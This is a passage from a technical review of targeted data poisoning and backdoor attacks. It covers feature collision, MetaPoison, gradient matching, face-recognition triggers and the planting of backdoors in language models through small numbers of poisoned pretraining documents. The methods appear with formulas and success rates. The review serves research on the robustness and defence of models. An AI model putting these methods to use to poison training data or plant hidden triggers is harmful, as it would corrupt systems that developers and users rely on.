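Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of each test. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained copies of the network, a target and base images. In the original papers, feature collision experiments had only 30 trials each and convex polytope experiments had 50, mostly or entirely with one pair of classes.

In the feature collision experiment, the victim was a small variant of AlexNet, an architecture from 2012. It trained on CIFAR-10, then trained further on the same images with 50 poisons among them. The attack succeeded in 92% of trials. The convex polytope experiment used ResNet-18, a more common network, and retrained only the final layer, on 500 images including five poisons. That attack succeeded in 88% of trials.

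The other two attacks were backdoors triggered by a small patch. The following table shows how changes to the experiments affected the success rates. The standard errors are up to five percentage points.

| Change to the original experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Augmentation and normalisation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% | – | – |
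| Augmentation and normalisation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) | 80% | 18% |
| Extractor trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| No pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (already unknown) | 2% |

Augmentation, which is standard practice with images, weakened every attack. It also made the victims more accurate, with ResNet-18's test accuracy rising from 87% to 95%. The paper's main text gives success rates with augmentation of 51% for feature collision and about 19% for convex polytope. The convex polytope rate matches neither of those in the appendix, which appear in the table above.

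Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that networks trained with SGD are harder to poison than those trained with Adam, the optimiser in both original experiments. The convex polytope results fit this conclusion, but feature collision did slightly better against SGD. They never changed the optimiser without adding augmentation.

Training the extractor on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, is closer to real transfer learning, because the extractor has not already seen the victim's images. In this more realistic setting, feature collision's success rate fell to 16%, but convex polytope succeeded every time.

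In most rows of the table, the attacker computes the poison on the same kind of network the victim uses, so those rows don't test a wrong guess about the architecture. When the attack fails there, it fails because it was never strong against that kind of network. Feature collision had a 4% success rate against ResNet-18 whether or not the attacker knew the architecture. Convex polytope shows the effect of missing knowledge more clearly. It worked well against a known ResNet-18, but its success rate dropped to 16% when the victim turned out to use MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones.

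The size of the victim's dataset also affected the results, even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. So an attacker who knows what fraction of the data they control can't predict the result without also knowing the size of the dataset.

### One test for all the attacks

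Schwarzschild and colleagues then designed a standard test with data augmentation, random targets and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. In the transfer learning version, the victim freezes a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poisons. The attacker has a trained ResNet-18, which the victim also uses in the white-box test. In the black-box test, the victim uses VGG11 or MobileNetV2, and the attacker doesn't have that network's architecture or weights.

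A second version uses TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The extractor learns from half of the classes and the victim trains on the other half, with 250 poisons. In other tests, the victim trains the whole network from random weights. The attacks tested this way include Witches' Brew, which makes the poisons' training gradients resemble the gradient that would train the network to misclassify the target.

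| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unknown extractor | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
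| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Bullseye polytope was by far the best attack on a known extractor, but replacing the extractor cut its success rate by about 90% on both datasets. Even the remaining 8.5% success rate may overstate the poison's effect, because the black-box victims misclassified 20–25% of CIFAR-10 test images without any poison. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a random target would get the attacker's label 2–3% of the time anyway.

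The appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 figures for feature collision (16% and 3.5%) and convex polytope (24% and 4.5%), but the same figures for bullseye polytope.

For Witches' Brew, the 26% is an average over three victims. The attack succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 (the architecture the attacker had), 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. In all three cases, the attacker could not know the victim's random starting weights. Knowing the architecture seems to have helped considerably, although ResNet-18 may just be easier to poison.

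### How much depends on the surrogate

The benchmark covers only a few pairs of attacker and victim networks, because each trial requires training a classifier. The black-box transfer tests also change the architecture and the weights together, so they don't show how well an attack would work if the attacker correctly guessed "ResNet-18" but had different weights from the victim's.

Aghakhani and colleagues computed five poisons on 18 surrogate networks with six architectures, then attacked eight victims that retrained only their final layer on 500 images. Six victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates but had different weights, and the other two had architectures that no surrogate used. Across 450 attacks covering every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the bullseye polytope method succeeded 41% of the time on average.

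This is much better than 8.5%, but the attacker had several advantages besides the extra surrogates. The limit on pixel changes was about three times as large, and the surrogates had learned from the same images as the victim's extractor. When the two sets of images did not overlap, the success rate fell to 20–25%, and bullseye polytope was hardly better than convex polytope.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that using several surrogate networks helps. With 250 poisons computed on one network, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials against the known extractor and 17% against unknown ones. With poisons computed on several architectures, the rates were 79% and 69%. But 250 poisons is a lot, since the victim has only 250 images of the base class. With 50 poisons, using several architectures raised the success rate against unknown extractors from 7% to 19.5%.

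An attacker who doesn't know the extractor can thus partly compensate by using more surrogates and more poisons. Adding poisons may be harder than adding surrogates. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 pictures.

### Do poisons generally transfer?

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, write that attack transferability "is found to be generally high" and therefore plays a significant role in data poisoning. For the first claim, they cite a study by Demontis and colleagues in which some poisons lost almost all their effect on a different learner. Cox and Bunzel's own paper is about test-time attacks and contains no poisoning experiment.

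The benchmark gives little support to such a general claim about poisoning. When the attacker had one surrogate, 25 poisons on CIFAR-10 or 250 on TinyImageNet, and could change the pixels only slightly, no attack succeeded more than 10.5% of the time against an unknown feature extractor. Poisons can transfer much better when the attacker uses many surrogates, especially if some resemble the victim's network, but this takes more computing power and a good idea of what the victim might use.

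Two recent papers repeat some of the benchmark's attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find poisons in a training set, but first measures the attacks without any defence. The tests used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and limited pixel changes to 8, 16 or 22 out of 255. When the attacker knew the feature extractor, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials, while feature collision's success rate rose from 15% at the smallest limit to 35% at the largest. Gradient matching, the method of Witches' Brew, was tested against networks trained from scratch, with the attacker knowing the architecture and training procedure but not the weights. Its success rate rose from 75% to 100%.

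Each setting had only 20 trials, so one success changes the success rate by five percentage points. Still, the results suggest that the benchmark's single, strict limit on pixel changes made some attacks less successful.

The other retest, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, shows how much an attack's success depends on the target. It used gradient matching on 100 photographs of planes and tried each of the nine wrong labels on every photograph, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attempts worked in every run and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of their runs.

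Images that clean networks classify correctly throughout training tend to be the hardest to attack. With a known extractor, bullseye polytope succeeded against 50% of such images and 95% of those the networks often got wrong during training. For feature collision, the figures were 1% and 28%. A success rate averaged over random targets, as in the benchmark, may therefore be a poor estimate for the particular image an attacker cares about. The difference between the two kinds of image did not hold consistently on TinyImageNet.

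In their transfer learning tests, both papers gave the attacker the victim's extractor. Their results confirm that bullseye polytope is strong under that assumption, but offer no new evidence on poisons computed on a different extractor. Both also tested bullseye polytope against networks trained from scratch, and Han and colleagues report a 30% success rate on TinyImageNet.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

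The survey by Grosse and colleagues, run from April to July 2023, gives some idea of how often outsiders have the access that white-box attacks assume. Only 7.7% of respondents said their model was publicly available, and 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, was to let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but not access the model or the training data. Another 25.1% gave access to none of these, and 1.8% gave access to all of them.

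These answers rule out fewer poisoning attacks than they might seem to. Feature collision and the polytope attacks need the extractor the victim starts from, which can be public even if the finished classifier is private. Only 24.3% of the respondents said they used no third-party models. Fine-tuning may change the extractor, though, which would make the original file less useful to the attacker.

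Grosse and colleagues asked how secret respondents kept the encoding of their inputs, but discarded the answers as uninformative. The survey's respondents were mostly from Europe and North America, its margin of error is about six percentage points, and a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the four questions about access. The answers cover only the channels that practitioners know about, so real exposure may be greater.

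Suppose an attacker using bullseye polytope thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the victim uses a particular extractor, and computes the poison on that one. If the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results apply, the attack succeeds 85% of the time when the guess is right and 8.5% when it is wrong, so the expected success rate is 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 8.5%, or about 28%. If the chance of a right guess were three in four, the expected rate would be about 66%.

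## MetaPoison: simulating many possible training runs

When a victim trains a network from random starting weights, the attacker has no ready-made feature extractor to copy. Even if the attacker guesses the architecture and all the settings correctly, the victim's starting weights and the order of the images will differ from those in any run the attacker can try. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) therefore simulates many training runs and looks for one poison that works in all of them. It was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch.

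### Looking two steps ahead

The attacker wants the model to classify a particular image, say a photograph of a bird, as a dog, and can alter some of the dog pictures in the training set. The attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in addition to a slight shift in the picture's colours.

An exact solution would require differentiating through the victim's whole run, which here means about 100,000 training steps. MetaPoison differentiates through only two. Let w₀ be the weights of a partly trained surrogate, x the poison images, T the training loss and α the step size. The attacker simulates

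w₁ = w₀ − α∇T(w₀, x)

w₂ = w₁ − α∇T(w₁, x)

and then computes A(w₂), the loss on the bird image when its label is "dog". Differentiating back through the two steps shows how each pixel of the poison affected A, and the attacker changes the pixels to lower it.

The full procedure uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training. The first has trained for one epoch (one pass over the data), the second for two, and so on. The attacker then repeats four steps, 60 times in most of the experiments:

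1. Copy each surrogate's weights and train the copy for two steps on data that includes the poison.
2. Measure A on each copy.
3. Average the 24 values and change the poison's pixels in the direction that lowers the average.
4. Train each original surrogate for one more epoch. Restart any that has passed the last stage from new random weights.

Making 500 poisons this way took about six hours on one graphics processor.

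Two steps are rarely enough to change the target's label. In one test, the average of A over the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4, but a network gives the target the attacker's label only when A is below zero. The poison still worked on real victims because it repeats a small push in the same direction throughout a long training run. The average stopped falling after about 25 rounds, but the success rate on newly trained victims kept rising for up to 200. An attacker who watched only the surrogates' loss would therefore stop too early. Finding out how good the poison was would require training complete models.

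### Why one surrogate is not enough

Poisons that Huang and colleagues computed on a single surrogate did not work against new networks. The problem resembles overfitting, with the surrogates as training examples and the victim's run as the test. Five hundred small colour images contain about 1.5 million adjustable values, more than enough to exploit the peculiarities of one network at one moment in its training.

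Suppose one change to the poison alters A by −5 on the first of three surrogates and by +1 on the other two, while a second change alters it by −1, −2 and −1. An attacker with only the first surrogate would choose the first change. The second change has the better average over all three (−1.33 against −1), and it lowers A on every surrogate.

The success rate rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights helped less, raising the success rate from 51% to 60% over 100 victim training runs. Looking only one step ahead gave worse poisons, but anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well. Huang and colleagues suggest that a short look-ahead may even reduce overfitting, because poisons made with an exact gradient for one run would fit that run too closely.

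### Meta-learning as the attacker's tool

The "meta" in MetaPoison comes from meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. One common method searches for good starting weights. The model trains for a few steps on a task, and the developer then differentiates through those steps to adjust the starting weights so that the next round of training goes better. MetaPoison also differentiates through training steps, but it adjusts the poison's pixels instead of the starting weights.

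The victim in these experiments trains an ordinary image classifier on an ordinary dataset, without meta-learning. The names can mislead because the main network's architecture comes from a well-known meta-learning paper, but Huang and colleagues borrowed only the arrangement of layers.

MetaPoison also points out a difference between poisoning and meta-learning. In meta-learning, the same party runs the inner and outer processes, so it knows the starting weights and can choose the batches. A poisoner runs only the outer process, and the victim runs the inner one with new random starting weights and a new batch order. The attacker can't know these in advance, so it uses the 24 surrogates instead.

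A victim may also use a meta-learned classifier, in which case the meta-learned parameters are part of the victim's learning algorithm. An attacker who has a copy of these parameters knows their values, whereas MetaPoison has to average over possible values.

### Victims trained from scratch

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, using poisoned dog pictures to make models misclassify birds and poisoned frog pictures to make them misclassify planes. For each pair of classes and each architecture, they attacked ten target images and trained six victims per target. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time. The older feature collision attack never succeeded against victims trained from scratch.

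One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, a tenth of its dogs. That tenth is similar to the share of results that came from the largest single source when Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the dataset's classes. The attack succeeded considerably less often with 50 poisons, but a single altered dog image still occasionally worked against a ResNet20, a small network of the same type as ResNet-18.

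Knowing the starting weights makes the attack much easier. In a separate experiment, the victim fine-tuned a network whose weights the attacker knew, and 25 poisons were enough for a 100% success rate. The two experiments differ in other ways, so not all of the gap comes from the starting weights.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the poison still works when the attacker guesses the victim's settings wrong. The surrogates all used a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no augmentation. The researchers changed these settings for the victims and trained 30 victim networks for each of ten targets. Augmentation and large changes to the learning rate or batch size reduced the success rate, but not drastically.

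Huang and colleagues also changed the architecture, using ResNet20, VGG13 (an older design) and ConvNetBN, a six-layer network. Poisons computed on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two, but poisons computed on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. They suspect the reason is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. VGG13 lacks it, and computing the poison on a network that has it may discourage overfitting. An attacker can find such differences without access to the victim by testing poisons on several architectures, and can then use the best one as the surrogate.

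The method also works for some other goals. By altering 10% of the training set, Huang and colleagues made networks misclassify a chosen bird or plane. The altered pictures came from the target's own class, as they would if someone altered their own photographs to avoid recognition. These attacks succeeded 100% and 95% of the time. Attempts to lower accuracy on all inputs raised the error by only a few percentage points.

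### A commercial service as the victim

Huang and colleagues had built all of these victim networks themselves. For a more independent test, they used Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's data. The customer can choose how long to train and how fast the finished model should be, but cannot see the architecture or training method.

The researchers used ResNet20 surrogates to poison dog images in CIFAR-10, uploaded the dataset, and trained two models for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. This estimate is rough because each of the 20 models accounts for five percentage points, but it shows that poison can work on a training system the attacker knows almost nothing about. The success rate also seems considerably lower than the 70% or more that the ResNet20 poisons achieved on the researchers' own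 networks, although those tests used twice as many poisons.

Anyone can rent the same service, so an attacker who knows the victim will use it can train models there first and release only a poison that works. The attacker would not need to learn anything about the architecture.

AutoML was a black box only in that the attacker didn't know its learning algorithm. The surrogate models were trained on CIFAR-10, the same dataset the victim used, and the attacker had the exact image that the victim's model would later misclassify. Someone posting pictures on the web usually wouldn't know the rest of the training set or how many of those pictures a victim will collect.

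The attack may work about as well when the victim uses only some of the poison. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisoned dog images and gave the victim a random 500 of them. These worked better than 500 images that were poisoned as a set and all given to the victim, perhaps because a larger set is easier to optimise.

### Matching gradients instead of simulating runs

Several of the same researchers soon developed an attack that needs less computation, described in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020). An unrestricted attacker would add the bird image to the training set with the label "dog", and training would then lower A directly. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can alter real dog pictures so that they push the network's weights in the same direction as the mislabelled bird would.

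For a surrogate with weights w, the attacker minimises

1 − cos(∇A(w), Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, w)),

where ℓ(xᵢ, w) is the training loss on poison image xᵢ with its correct label, the gradients are with respect to the weights, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The expression is zero when the poisons' combined gradient points exactly the same way as the target's.

Suppose a network has only two weights, the target's gradient is (3, 4), and two poisons, both pictures of dogs, have gradients (1, 0) and (0.5, 2). Neither poison's gradient points in the same direction as the target's, but their sum, (1.5, 2), does. If the victim trains on both pictures and takes a gradient descent step of size 0.1 using this sum, the weights change by (−0.15, −0.2) and A falls by about 0.15 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.25.

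Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient stays sufficiently aligned with the target's and the steps are small enough, ordinary training lowers A at every step. But the attacker arranges this alignment only at the surrogate's weights, so whether it lasts throughout the victim's run, as the victim's weights change, is an empirical question. In the run they examined, the alignment was positive on average throughout training with poison but turned negative without it.

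The gradient matching attack of Geiping and colleagues needs only one trained surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, and simulates no training steps. They estimate that MetaPoison requires as much computation as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, and that their own optimisation requires about one epoch's worth. Poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take MetaPoison more than 500 days on a single graphics processor, while gradient matching took less than four hours.

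It was also more effective when the victim trained under realistic conditions, including data augmentation. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and each pixel changed by at most 16 out of 255, it succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned and a pixel limit of 8, it succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

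### What gradient matching still assumes

The calculation uses the poisons, the target and a trained network, but not the rest of the training data. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues downloaded pretrained models. These had been trained on the same dataset as the victims, so the researchers also ran a test with less overlap. They trained the surrogate on a random half of ImageNet and the victim on a new random half, which included only about half of the poison. Four of five attacks succeeded, and three of five did when the surrogate and the victim each had only 30% of the data. These samples are small, but they suggest that the attacker does not need the victim's exact dataset.

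The architecture mattered more. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, poisons computed on ResNet-18 succeeded only 8% of the time against VGG11. Computing them on six surrogates, two each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, raised this to 35%. These surrogates included the victim's architecture, so the improvement shows the value of a good list of candidates.

Geiping and colleagues tested one target against Google Cloud AutoML, training five models on a poisoned ImageNet. The attacker's label was among the top five predictions for every model but ranked first for only one. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32, four times the limit in their main ImageNet example.

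Geiping and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing the architecture but nothing about the training procedure. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, which tests the same method, lists the training procedure as known to the attacker. Experiments with augmentation suggest that the second description is more accurate. When neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, and recovered to 91% when the attacker applied similar random crops and flips while computing the poison. The attacker knew what kind of cropping to expect, though not which crop the victim would make of any image.

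A victim can weaken the attack by adding random noise to the gradients during training, but pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knows how much noise the victim adds can counter this defence by adding the same amount when computing the poison, which Geiping and colleagues found worked well.

### New views of the target and wrong guesses about augmentation

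Both attacks were designed for one exact image. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied targets that are physical objects, which a camera may see from any side. They used photographs of 20 cars, each turning through a full circle. When the attacker had only one photograph, Witches' Brew worked mainly for views close to that one.

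Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker ten photographs of each car and tested the poison on the others. They also changed the objective to match the size of the target's gradient as well as its direction. A clean-label poison normally has a small gradient because the network already classifies it correctly, so it may change the weights too little even if the direction is right. On CIFAR-10, matching both size and direction raised the average success rate across four architectures from 64% to 83%.

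These poisons transferred fairly well. Those computed on VGG11 succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18, 74% against MobileNetV2 and 61% against LeViT-384, which also has attention layers, the main component of modern language models. The pixel limit was 16, twice the benchmark's.

A wrong guess about augmentation could lower the attack's success rate more than a wrong guess about the architecture. This table gives the success rates against ResNet-18 when the attacker had the right architecture.

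| Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Direction only (Witches' Brew) | Direction and size (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82% | 90% |
| Yes | No | 12% | 34% |
| No | Yes | 39% | 63% |
| No | No | 39% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know whether the victim will use augmentation can get a decent result either way by not simulating it. But with their method, simulating augmentation gives a higher expected success rate if the chance that the victim uses it is above about 63%. Augmentation is standard for images, so most attackers should probably simulate it.

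Other processing that the attacker has not simulated can destroy the poison. When Chen and colleagues compressed the training images as JPEGs, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 0.07%, though the victim's accuracy also fell from 92% to 84%. Many websites recompress uploaded pictures, so a poison could lose its effect before anyone collects it. An attacker who expected compression might be able to compute a poison that survives it, but this experiment did not test that.

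As with bullseye polytope, success also depends on how easily clean networks classify the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the plane photographs that were easiest to classify and 94% on the hardest. On VGG-13, for one class of target, it succeeded 9–22% of the time on the easiest targets, depending on the label the attacker wanted, and 100% on the hardest. Measuring how easily a target is classified requires only clean training runs, so an attacker with surrogates could estimate this before computing any poison.

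### Models that keep adapting during use

Some deployed models continue to learn from the unlabelled inputs they receive. This is called test-time adaptation, and it can help when, for example, the pictures become blurrier than those the model trained on. It also lets an attacker submit inputs that change how the model handles other people's inputs.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, consider an attacker who has the published model that adaptation starts from but does not know the adaptation method, its settings or the other users' inputs. The attacker wants the model to give a particular label to any input with a chosen pattern, while keeping predictions for other inputs roughly normal.

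To prepare, the attacker repeatedly splits their own images into three random groups. One group stands in for victims and carries the pattern, another contains the small alterations the attacker is optimising, and the third stands in for harmless inputs from other users. The attacker runs each mixed batch through the starting model and adjusts the alterations until the model gives the stand-in victims the desired label. Nguyen and Nguyen call this meta-learning because the alterations have to work across many random batches. Unlike MetaPoison, the attack doesn't simulate any weight updates.

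It doesn't need them because of batch normalisation. Suppose three inputs produce the values 1, 2 and 3 somewhere in the network. Their average is 2, so the third input is above average. If an attacker adds an input with the value 10, the average becomes 4 and the third input is now below it. Its normalised value has changed sign although the input is the same, so later layers may classify it differently.

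When the attacker controlled half of each batch, the attack succeeded 67–97% of the time across three image collections, five adaptation methods and two patterns. It succeeded about 60% of the time on average when the attacker's share varied randomly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%. Two earlier attacks almost never worked in this setting as originally designed, but did much better when Nguyen and Nguyen optimised them on the same simulated batches.

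The attacker did not know which of the five adaptation methods the victim used, but all five adjust the batch normalisation layers and rely on statistics from the current batch. The attack was much weaker against a method that averages the model's weights over time, with a success rate of about 13%. Blurring, cropping and flipping the attacker's images raised the rate to 41%.

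## Planted patterns that need no knowledge of the training

The attackers in the previous sections rely on their own models, which may differ too much from the victim's for the attack to work. A backdoor attacker doesn't need a model. They add the same trigger to a few training examples and give them all the label they want, so that the victim's algorithm learns to associate the trigger with that label. This assumes only that the algorithm learns patterns that predict the label, as any competent learner does.

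### One backdoor under three learning rules

The number line example can illustrate this with a second feature, which is 10 when an input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The clean examples are still at 0, 1 and 2 for class A and at 8, 9 and 10 for class B, and none of them carries the trigger. The attacker adds two examples at 1 and 2 that carry the trigger and are labeled B.

Suppose the victim's classifier receives an input at 1.5 with the trigger, which is the point (1.5, 10). Its two closest neighbours are the poisons, so one-nearest-neighbour labels it B. Three-nearest-neighbour does the same, because two of the three neighbours are poisons. Under nearest-centroid, A's average is (1, 0) and B's is (6, 4). The squared distance from the input is 100.25 to A's average and 56.25 to B's, so the label is again B. Without the trigger, all three rules label the input A.

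The same two poisons therefore work whichever rule the victim uses. In the earlier version of the example, the attacker needed three, each aimed at particular rules.

The attacker can still choose a bad trigger. If the second feature were 1 instead of 10, the two neighbour rules would label the input B, but nearest-centroid would label it A. The trigger would have no effect on a learner that discarded the second feature.

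### Triggers for face recognition

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tests such attacks on face-recognition neural networks. The attacker might be an insider on the team that collects photographs for a door-entry system, who wants the system to mistake them for a colleague. The attacker can add a few photographs with labels of their choice, but knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

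The victim trained a network called DeepID from random weights on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, the attacker made five copies of one photograph with slight random noise and labelled them as the colleague. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified the original and 20 new noisy copies as the colleague. Its accuracy on other people hardly changed.

A pattern can serve as a trigger for anyone who wears or displays it. When the researchers pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 photographs, about 90% of other faces with the same sunglasses passed as the target. Real sunglasses worked less consistently. With 40 poisons, two of five volunteers wearing them fooled the network from every angle tested, but the other three could not fool it from every angle even with 200.

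These numbers are small compared with 600,000, but each person had only about 470 photographs on average, so the 57 poisons would be about a tenth of a typical target's photographs. The victim also drew the same number of photographs of each person in every pass over the data, so the other 1,282 people did not dilute the poison much.

Chen and colleagues attribute their success to generalisation. A large network can fit nearly all its training examples, including the poisons, and what it learns carries over to similar inputs. The attacker's later inputs are similar to the poisons because the attacker makes both in the same way.

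The researchers tried a second victim, which took the pretrained network VGG-Face and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The table compares the number of poisons used, with the success rate in brackets.

| Trigger | DeepID, all layers trained | VGG-Face, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| Cartoon blended into the picture | 230 (96%) | 1,154 (93%) |
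| Random noise blended into the picture | 115 (97%) | 11 (almost 100%) |
| Purple sunglasses | 57 (about 90%) | 230 (93%) |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in the poisons | 57 (over 90%) | 1,154 (95%) |

Every trigger worked on both networks, but the number of poisons needed depended heavily on the network. Changing the network made the cartoon and the sunglasses harder to plant and the random noise much easier. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training is less able to choose a good trigger and should plan to use more poisons.

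### What an ideal classifier does with a trigger

Papers from 2026 make similar assumptions about the backdoor attacker. In *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters, optimiser, starting weights or training procedure. Unlike the 2017 insider, this attacker can see the whole clean training set.

The attacker runs the images through a public pretrained network and sorts them into one group per poison. They then add the trigger to the most typical image in each group and change its label. The average success rate was 96% with 20 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and somewhat larger shares of poisons in two other datasets. The attacker uses the public network only to choose which images to poison, so it doesn't have to resemble the victim's closely.

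Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, turn the assumption of competence into mathematics. They suppose that the victim's classifier is as accurate as any classifier could be on the poisoned data. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the data, p(x) the density of clean inputs at x, and q(x) the density of triggered inputs there. Let c(x) be the probability that a clean input at x has the attacker's label. The ideal classifier then gives that label the probability

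[(1 − ρ) p(x) c(x) + ρ q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x)].

Suppose that 1% of the data is poisoned and clean inputs at x never have the attacker's label. If a triggered input is as likely to fall at x as a clean input is, the attacker's label gets a probability of 1% there. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the label gets 10 / (0.99 + 10), or about 91%. The attacker should therefore choose triggers that make inputs look unlike any clean data.

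This formula doesn't include the victim's architecture or optimiser. Wang and colleagues defend its underlying assumption by arguing that large networks can approximate any function, but a network can still fail to learn a rare pattern from limited data. Their attacker also needs a clean classifier to design the triggers. In the standard tests, this classifier had the same architecture as the victim's on three of four datasets and came from the same family on the fourth, so those tests provide little evidence about how the attack performs when the attacker guesses the architecture badly.

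### Backdoors in language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

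The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated each test with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

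Smaller experiments varied other parts of the training. Some continued training Pythia, a published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and others fine-tuned Llama 3.1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Point in Pythia's training when the poison arrived | Little difference |
| Many poisons packed into each batch | More poisons needed |
| Learning rate when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | 20 poisons needed at the highest rate, 90 at the lowest |
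| All poisons at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, with a falling learning rate | Much less effective |
| Further training on clean data | Backdoor weakened, in some cases almost to nothing |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service without knowing the training method, so it was a real black box. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

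The attack on pretraining therefore does not depend on the exact size of the model or dataset. But the 72 models in the main experiment were all dense transformers, which pass every input through the whole network, and were all trained in the standard way. The results don't cover, for example, models that pass each input through only part of the network.

Before releasing a model, developers also train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tested only a simplified, unrealistic version of this, in which they taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the success of the German backdoor to below 30% in GPT-3.5 and almost to zero in Pythia.

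Later training does not always remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked one through several training stages in a 4-billion-parameter model. With 32 attempts allowed per test, the success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 20% after two more stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning. Perhaps the model had to learn to follow instructions before it could carry out the planted behaviour. These results come from a single training run, and the poisoned share of the data was about 600 times that of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

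Graf and colleagues found the opposite with poisons that use no trigger and make a model favour one name over another. Models of different sizes learned this preference about equally well in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

The stage of pretraining can matter too. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the effect of gibberish and of sudden changes of language in the training text, and found that a model's sensitivity changed during training. An attacker who ignores the details of training therefore still relies on assumptions about how long it lasts and what comes after it.

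### Pictures that spoil a training set

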